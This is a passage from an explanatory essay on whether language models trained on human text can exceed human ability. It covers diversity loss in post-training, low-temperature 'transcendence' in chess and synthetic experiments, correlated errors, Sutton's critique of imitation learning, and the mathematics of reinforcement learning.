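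Other kinds of sameness are harder to explain as faithful imitation. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on a task that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible, and reports that, on average, 25.5% of a model's words came from the ten it used most. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families. This study has no human comparison either, but "quasar" is an unusual word for three separately developed families to use so often.

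### How much of the narrowing comes from post-training

Comparing a deployed model with its own base model requires no human answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison using Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, programming and story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

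They followed two main lines of post-training. The Think line learned from step-by-step solutions by two other models, and the Instruct line then learned from a broader set of examples. Both lines next had preference training, which makes the better of two responses more likely, followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed variety, in percentage points, with the base model's level set at 100%.

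| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

About two thirds of the base model's variety disappeared after pretraining. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of it on average. In this model family, most of the sameness comes from the examples and preferences that developers chose, which is evidence against blaming the original next-token objective.

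Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so losing it is desirable. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of basic programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories have no wrong answers to remove, and the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after post-training. The content of the stories became more similar, although their wording became more varied. A language model acting as judge still chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

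### Raters' preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* traces part of the loss to the people whose ratings guide preference training. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. To look for this in ratings of model responses, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as:

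reward = true quality + α · log(probability under the base model) + noise

If raters didn't care how typical a response was, α would be 0. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07 with two different base models. Because the paired responses matched only on correctness, some of this preference for typical text could reflect its real advantages, such as clarity.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight of that penalty, and several responses are equally good, the best strategy gives each one a probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 3, these become 78%, 17% and 5%. This is the temperature formula with T = 1/3, applied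 to whole responses instead of single tokens. Preference training can thus concentrate a mixture of answers on the most common one, even if the user leaves the temperature at 1.

The fit used the average probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole response, so the estimates of α establish a direction but not the size of γ. Raters' taste also cannot be the only cause, because Olmo 3's largest losses came from fine-tuning on examples. Other models wrote many of those examples and may have passed on their own narrowness. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

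### How far prompts and further training restore variety

If post-training hides the base model's mixture without erasing it, a different prompt may bring some of it back. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The table gives the paper's average variety scores across models, on a scale where 100 means the answers have nothing in common.

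| | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method multiplied variety by 1.6 to 2.1, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. But just asking for a list produced 59% to 89% of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that stating probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

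Rewording a request for a single answer helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss of variety on their own. They tested this by stopping the Think models from reasoning before answering, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost no variety. They did not try asking for several answers at once, so their result is compatible with the gains from lists.

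Changing the model's parameters can also help. *CreativityNeuro* adjusted them directly and reduced the share of words that came from each model's ten most common by 10.2 percentage points. In Olmo 3, fine-tuning on the Instruct line's broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think line's fine-tuning had removed, but later stages removed much of it again. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to the target whether it starts with too little or too much.

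## How a model trained only to imitate can outperform its sources

According to premise 3, a model that reproduces the aggregate cannot do better than the people who wrote it. A short proof shows this in one idealised case. Outside that case, models trained only to imitate have outperformed all their sources, without reinforcement learning or tools.

### Where premise 3 is true

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model scoring higher on average than the best of the experts it learned from. An expert here is anyone who supplied training data, however unskilled. The score, or reward, can be any number that depends on the question and the answer, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

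In their idealised setting, k experts answer the same range of questions, and each training example comes from one of them, picked at random with equal chances. The model has unlimited data and learns perfectly, so its probabilities match an equal mixture of the experts. Proposition 1 of the paper states that this model, sampled at temperature 1, cannot beat the best expert. If R(i) is the average reward of expert i, the proof takes two lines:

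R(model) = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)] / k

R(model) ≤ the largest of R(1), R(2), …, R(k)

The first line holds because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Sampling from the mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and using that expert's answer, so the model's expected reward is the average of theirs. The second line holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. For example, a model that copies three experts who are right 70%, 60% and 50% of the time is right 60% of the time.

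The proof assumes sampling at temperature 1 and that every expert is an equally likely source on every question. The second assumption is rarely true of real writers. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each scores 70%. If each writes only about their own field, a model that imitates their writing perfectly scores 90%, even at temperature 1, because it learned medical answers only from the doctor and legal answers only from the lawyer.

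### Low temperature as a vote

Even if a model weights its sources equally, it can outperform them when sampled at a lower temperature. Suppose every writer gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. A model that samples from this same distribution is right 40% of the time, like the writers. But the right answer is four times as likely as any other, so a model that always picks the most likely answer, as it does at temperature zero, is always right.

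The same setting can also make a model worse. If 55% of writers give the same wrong answer and the other 45% are right, the most likely answer is always wrong. The table shows how often the model is right in both cases.

| Temperature | Errors scattered over six answers | 55% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that sampling at every temperature below some threshold beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the likeliest answer does. They describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, though the right answer needs only more support than any single wrong answer, not an actual majority.

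That support can be very small. Suppose ten experts each know one of ten fields perfectly and guess at random among ten answers in the other nine. Across all ten fields, each expert alone is right 19% of the time. On any question, one expert knows the answer and nine guess, so an equal mixture of their answers gives the right answer a probability of 0.19 and each wrong answer 0.09. Picking the most likely answer is therefore right every time.

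The effect can occur with only one person as the source. The pupil in the earlier example, who writes 7 × 8 = 54 one time in ten, is less accurate than a model that is trained only on that pupil's answers and always gives the most likely one.

The comparison with a vote is only approximate for answers longer than one token, as the earlier example of Paris and New York shows. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that sampling at a low temperature is not the same as favouring the most likely whole answers, and they say it is a common misconception that the two are equivalent.

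### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Chess is a good test of this explanation because the sources have ratings. Zhang and colleagues collected about a billion human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the game records character by character. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game but no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

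Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140, based on games against programs that imitate human players. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings near 1500. A player with a 500-point lead is expected to score roughly 95% against the lower-rated player, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. Both models exceeded their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500 at any temperature.

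The improvement came mostly from a few decisive positions. The researchers used Stockfish to evaluate 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, comparing the moves it made near temperature 0 with those it would have made at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves matching Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

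Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they found that players' moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. This is a correlation across only three datasets, and it leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. More direct support comes from a simulation in which five artificial experts classified data using noisy copies of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low.

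Rare positions also complicate the comparison with a vote. After about move 16, most positions occurred only once in the data, so there were no competing moves to count. To play well in those positions, the model must have estimated what players would do from the moves they made in similar ones.

### Combining what different sources know

Abreu and colleagues extended this work by distinguishing three ways for a model to outperform its sources. Denoising removes errors that differ from source to source, as in the chess experiment. In selection, the model answers each question as the sources who know about it would, as in the example of the doctor and the lawyer. In generalization, it combines knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

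They tested all three on a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. The names were invented, so a language model could not have learned anything about them beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs of plain sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers fine-tuned a language model on these paragraphs and then had it complete sentences about the true facts.

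In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. For any given fact, about 20 experts therefore agreed on the truth, while the errors of the other 80 were scattered over many entities. GPT-2, trained on 10 million of the experts' paragraphs, completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most likely token. At temperature 1, it stayed close to the experts' 20%, as Proposition 1 predicts.

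To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert more knowledge of some fields than of others. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. It was more accurate the more the experts kept to fields they knew.

Generalization was harder. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and asked two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a film had received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award, so neither could answer. The training text included 80,000 two-step examples, but in each one, both facts belonged to a single expert's field.

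| Method | Correct answers to two-step questions across fields |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts rephrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The model completed the single facts almost perfectly, so when it failed, it had usually learned both facts but did not combine them. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner that favours simple rules should start combining facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough, since storing each fact once and using it twice is then simpler than memorising every example. The training data here contained 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, yet accuracy rose only to 34%. Either the margin needs to be larger or real training only partly finds the simple rule.

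Writing down the intermediate step helped much more. Once the model has named the screenwriter, an expert could have answered the remaining question, so the model only needs to select the right source twice to reach an answer that no single expert knew.

### Tests on full-scale language models

Nobody can repeat the chess experiment exactly with a large language model, because the people who wrote its training text have no ratings. Researchers have tested parts of the explanation instead.

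Zhang and colleagues asked several language models, ranging from 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved their answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, report larger effects on harder problems for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested the base model and a post-trained version on competition mathematics and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

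| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, mathematics | 39.0% | 63.1% |
| Base model, science | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Post-trained model, mathematics | 73.1% | 75.4% |
| Post-trained model, science | 35.9% | 35.1% |

Karan and Du had measured a smaller gain for the same base model in mathematics, from 49.8% to 62.8%. Another base model, trained specifically for mathematics, improved from 49.6% to 69.0%.

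The pattern fits the voting explanation. In mathematics, the base model often uses a sound method but makes scattered errors, which low temperature removes. On the four-option science questions, its accuracy at temperature 1 is barely above chance, so there is little knowledge for voting to draw on. The post-trained model gains little on either test, probably because post-training had already concentrated its probabilities, as it did in Olmo 3.

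Favouring probable text more strongly doesn't always improve a model's answers. Karan and Du developed a procedure that repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the version to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It raised the mathematical model's score from 69.0% to 74.8% without any training. But when Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen base model to favour probable whole answers as strictly as the mathematical target requires, its answers became uselessly short. Each additional token lowers a text's probability, so the likeliest text may be one that stops early.

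All these results compare a model with itself at a different temperature, so they don't show that it beat the people whose text it learned from. A test in neuroscience comes closer. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used 200 abstracts from 2023 articles in the Journal of Neuroscience. The researchers wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, and the task was to pick the original. They counted the version to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice, rather than having it write an answer.

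The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, were right 63.4% of the time. Accuracy was 66.2% among those who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on a given item. The language models averaged 81.4%, and each one beat the human average. Base models did better than versions of the same models further trained for conversation, so post-training does not explain the result.

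The models might have memorised the real abstracts. Luo and colleagues found no sign of this, and the models did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before training. However, the main statistical check is weak, because it also barely distinguished scientific articles known to be in some models' training data from articles known to be absent. The models might also have detected the altered wording without predicting anything. But they did much worse when the researchers showed them only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods too.

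The follow-up study *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) relied less on general web text. It trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text. This model scored 63% on the same test, about the same as the experts, and a version with 774 million parameters beat them. The experts did not write the training text, and choosing between two results is easier than forecasting one. Still, learning to predict the literature was enough for the larger model to judge new results better than people who work in the field.

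### Whether the ceiling disappears or only rises

The political scientist Henry Farrell welcomed the chess result as evidence that such models are not becoming intelligent in their own right. In *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, he argues that the model extracts what a group of players already knows collectively, and stresses that the method stopped working with better players. Zhang and colleagues say much the same about their own result. They found that low temperature removes errors, and present no evidence that it leads to new kinds of abstract reasoning or to solutions that a human expert could not devise. On this view, the model is limited by the group's collective knowledge rather than by the ability of its best member.

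The strength of this claim depends on what counts as beating people. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, defines four levels. An AI's error can be smaller than people's average error, the error of their average answer, or the error of the best single person. At the highest level, which he calls "super-strong", its error is smaller than that of whoever does best on each question.

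Farrell's description fits denoising and selection. In the fictional world, about 20 experts knew each fact that GPT-2 recovered by denoising, so the model outperformed every expert overall without producing any fact that was new to all of them. The chess models may likewise have outperformed every player without finding a move that none of them would have considered.

The two-step questions are different because no expert knew the answers, which only followed from facts that different members of the crowd knew. If that counts as collective knowledge, the ceiling is everything that follows from all the text people have written, including conclusions nobody has drawn. No person has read more than a tiny part of that text. This ceiling is far above the one premise 3 requires, but the low scores on two-step questions show that a model may not get near it by imitation alone.

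Cunningham suggests that a model could in principle learn two languages from different people and translate between them, even if no living person speaks both. In 2023 he did not know of anyone who had confirmed this. He also suggests that a model may outperform people without combining their conclusions, by finding a pattern in their recorded observations that they missed.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the astronomer Tycho Brahe to make this point in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on their book's website. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws of their motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from his data. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would be rewarded for finding those laws. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as possible in principle, and they mention studies in which language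 models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can therefore predict such data fairly well without finding the law behind it.

Even a model that had found the law might not state it when asked. Cunningham compares two prompts about the planet Venus. The first is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June, and the second is an unfinished sentence, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A good imitator should answer the question with what astronomers believed, and complete the sentence with what they would have seen. If the astronomers' theory was wrong, the completed sentence would be more accurate.

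### Shared errors and missing information

Imitation is most likely to preserve the errors that the sources share. In the forum post about guesses at an ox's weight, the author concludes that a language model can at best match the wisdom of the crowd. A commenter objected that combining people's judgments helps only if their mistakes are mostly random, and that most of the error might be bias. A reader of Farrell's essay likewise asked what happens when the orthodoxy is wrong, as it often has been.

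Selection doesn't help when the people who write most about a subject are the least accurate. Cunningham names conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as likely cases. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 for characteristics of Virgos, it listed the traits that astrologers attribute to them.

A larger crowd does not solve this problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a common cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If such a cause affects 10% of yes-or-no questions, a very large crowd will get about 10% of the questions wrong. On the other questions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right.

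According to a formula in the same paper, n voters whose errors have a correlation of γ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that judged other models' answers. By the formula, those ten are worth 3.5 independent judges, which matches their own estimate. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

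Consulting other models that learned in similar ways can fail to correct one model's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. These results come from models rather than human writers.

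Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, and Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among leading models, including those from different companies. Neither result shows that the shared errors come from human text, since similar training methods or questions with wrong official answers could also produce them.

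A model also can't recover information that none of its sources had. If every writer guesses at random among ten answers, each answer has a probability of 0.1, and lowering the temperature doesn't make the correct one more likely. A commenter on the forum post gave the example of a bacterium that scientists discovered after the training text ended. Nobody could derive its properties from first principles.

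Another commenter replied that the missing facts are sometimes implicit in what people have already recorded. Charles Darwin saw an orchid with an unusual shape and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist to feed from it. He could infer this because the orchid was evidence about the moth. Where the text contains no such evidence, a model that only imitates can write a plausible description of a new bacterium but has no way to check whether the description is true.

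## Learning from examples and learning from consequences

A model that only imitates never finds out whether what it wrote was right. Richard Sutton and David Silver make this their main argument against relying on human text, and their version doesn't depend on any claim about average writers. An example shows what someone did in a situation, but not what would have happened if they had done something else, and a learner that only copies it can't discover that the person was mistaken.

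### What examples leave out

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, explained his position in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He regards intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and denies that next-token prediction is a goal, because the model's predictions don't affect which tokens it receives. Without a goal, he argued, there is no ground truth. A chess player can check advice by trying it and seeing who wins, but nothing in next-token training defines the right thing to say. He also objected that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world predicts what will happen after an action.

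Patel objected that a next-token predictor does predict what comes next and adjusts when wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to that action.

Sutton's claim about ground truth is too strong, because some training text reports facts about the world, such as the experimental results in scientific papers. But the model can't choose which experiment to run. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and 30% of those who get it die, compared with 10% of those who don't. A model will predict well if it raises its forecast of death when a medical record includes "received the drug". But someone who concluded that the drug kills people, and withheld it, might do harm. Giving the drug to patients chosen at random would show whether it causes deaths, and a learner that only reads depends on somebody else to run that trial.

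Silver argues that a language model in a world where everyone believed the Earth was flat would repeat the belief if it had no means of testing it. Silver and Sutton (2025) make a similar argument from history in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. An AI that learned to reason from human thoughts and answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. With those from 1,000 years ago it might have used God, from 300 years ago Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago quantum mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles.

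A society that believed the Earth was flat would still record ships disappearing hull first and the round shadow on the moon during an eclipse. A good enough predictor could use these records to work out that the Earth is round, as Kepler used Brahe's records to work out the orbits of the planets. But it couldn't obtain observations that nobody had made, and if someone asked it about the shape of the Earth, it would probably answer that the Earth is flat, as the people who wrote its training text did.

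Silver and Sutton think that rewards based on human ratings have a similar defect. If an expert judges an agent's proposal before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on consequences instead. For example, an expert might dislike a cake recipe on paper, while someone who eats the cake reports that it tastes good. The eater's report is also a human judgment, but it depends on what the recipe produced. So reinforcement learning from human feedback may limit a model to what its raters can recognize as good.

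The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* covers a 2026 speech in which Sutton divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention: a system generates alternatives, finds out how good each one is, and keeps the successful ones. Language models produce plenty of variation, but according to Sutton they can't tell which of their new ideas are good, so they lose the good ones. The evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several images, or from a clear criterion such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs.

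Sutton directs this criticism at "ordinary" generative AI. He counts AlphaProof, a theorem prover, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, among the systems capable of true discovery, and both contain language models. He also lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it fits his account less well because it learned mainly from structures scientists had already measured. Those examples record how proteins fold rather than what people think about them, so learning from examples is a handicap mostly when the examples record human behaviour.

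Both men have since founded companies based on these ideas. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders"* (2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab.

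### Imitation as a starting point

In a longer reply published in October 2025, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel grants that next-token training teaches a model what a person was likely to say. He thinks it matters more whether such a model can then learn better from ground truth, and believes it obviously can. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications. Patel argues that they could not have done this starting from an untrained network, because a model has to get some answers right before rewards can teach it anything.

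An untrained model with the K2 Team's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens picks tokens more or less at random, so its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁵⁴. In a board game such as Go, by contrast, one of two random players always wins, so even random play produces a useful signal to learn from.

Rewards also carry little information. Patel points out that a single attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens and end in one score. A score of right or wrong conveys at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Next-token training corrects the model at every token, so the model acquires general competence much faster, even though this training gives no signal about which writers of its training text were right.

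When Patel suggested in the interview that imitation could be a starting point, Sutton disagreed. He said prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about something that the learner can later check, and language models have nothing to check it against. But he accepts prior knowledge in reinforcement learning, where the reward defines what is right. His objection therefore applies to a base model on its own, and is much weaker when a developer adds a reward that tracks the truth. He conceded that a model working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. He thought the physical world was different, because a learner there has to discover the consequences of its actions and can't simply calculate them.

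They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Instead, each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes small changes. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning, which people share with animals such as squirrels. Even on his account, people combine imitation with improvement.

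The remaining objection is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice researchers become attached to it. He repeated the point in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, adding that prior knowledge and learning should work together. He called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but depend on a finite internet. He also estimated that skilled use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

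Patel also expects later systems to resemble Sutton's vision. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels will run out, but societies could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without them. So Patel and Sutton mainly disagree about whether language models are a useful step toward better systems. Neither position implies that a model that starts from human text has to stay at the level of the text's writers.

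### Whether small errors add up

Imitation has another weakness, even when every example is correct. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the verge, it is in a situation that the recordings hardly cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it learned from.

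Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a task takes T steps, each wrong step adds a loss of at most 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters. They proved that the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell analysed a remedy in which the learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reached with the correct actions, and the learner trains on these labels. The bound then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little extra loss. If a single mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss, the bound is roughly Tε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches.

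The table uses an error rate of 0.01. The middle column gives the expected number of wrong steps for a learner that never recovers from its first mistake.

| Steps | Bound for examples only | Wrong steps with no recovery | Bound with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 901 | 10 |

Over 100 steps, the bound on mistakes for a learner that has only examples is 100, which allows a mistake at every step. But this is a worst case, and a learner that recovers from its mistakes by itself does much better.

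Next-token training is similar to learning from the driver's recordings, because the model trains on continuing text that someone else wrote but in use continues its own. Yann LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that this makes long answers almost certain to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct. With e = 0.01, that chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

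The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair one. But people correct themselves in writing, so the training text contains examples of recovery. Patel describes models that abandon an approach to a mathematics problem halfway through and start again. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, and a model that is off track recovers with probability 0.1 at each token. As the answer gets longer, the probability that the model is on track levels off at about 91%.

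Models' actual performance also conflicts with the prediction. Under LeCun's formula, a model that finishes half of its 20,000-token attempts can make no more than about one fatal error per 29,000 tokens. Either today's models are that reliable or they repair many of their errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it reported that the length of software tasks the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour. By late 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more.

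LeCun's formula still partly fits these results. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fits METR's data fairly well. At a constant rate, a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour ones. But the failure rate has fallen quickly from one generation of models to the next, so the formula doesn't establish a fixed limit.

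### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a model on situations that it reached by its own actions, so its mistakes become part of what it learns from. It also includes all of the steps in Sutton's account of discovery. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a typical version works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the problem, say eight, by sampling.
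2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each score. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to make tokens in attempts with positive weights more probable and tokens in attempts with negative weights less probable.
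5. The process repeats with new problems and the slightly changed model.

The adjustment to a right attempt has the same form as an adjustment in next-token training, since both raise the probability of a given text. But in reinforcement learning the model wrote that text, and the reward determines how strongly, and in which direction, to adjust. The two objectives are:

Next-token training: minimise the average of −log P(y) over texts y that people wrote

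Reinforcement learning: maximise the average of r(y) over texts y that the model wrote

Here P(y) is the probability that the model gives to a text and r(y) is the reward for that text. In the earlier example, the best next-token predictor of the pupil writes 7 × 8 = 54 one time in ten, as the pupil does. If the reward is 1 for 56 and 0 for anything else, the best policy is to answer 56 every time, even if nine pupils in ten write 54. The second objective contains no human text, so it doesn't reward agreement with the majority or anyone else.

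Human text comes back in if developers include the penalty, described earlier, for moving away from the base model. If Q(y) is the base model's probability for an output and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is:

P(y) = Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's probability by e⁵, or about 148, before this rescaling. If the base model is right 1% of the time, the right answers then have a combined weight of 0.01 × 148.4 = 1.484, and the wrong ones stay at 0.99. The new share of right answers is 1.484 / 2.474, or about 60%. The table gives the results for other starting points and for a weaker penalty.

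| Right answers from the base model | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 13% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000015% | 33% |

A correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion remains negligible under the stronger penalty but makes up a third of the output under the weaker one. Without any penalty, the best policy gives only correct answers, however rare they were at first.

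These figures describe the best policy in theory, but training still has to find it. If the base model is right 1% of the time, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a right answer. If it is right one time in a billion, it needs about a billion attempts on average to produce a right answer. Until then, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so every weight in step 3 is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

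### Which outputs rewards can reach

Premise 4, that later training only selects among what the model already produces, has a formal version. A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability greater than zero. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) restates a theorem by Wu and colleagues that, after training with verifiable rewards, a model's support lies within that of its base model. An output with zero probability never appears among the attempts, so it never earns a reward. The formula above gives the same result, since zero times 148 is zero.

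This theorem excludes almost nothing for an ordinary language model. The network's last step converts its scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability greater than zero. Every text that fits within the length limit therefore has some probability, including any correct proof. Software that samples only from the most likely tokens sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero, but that restriction is not part of the network.

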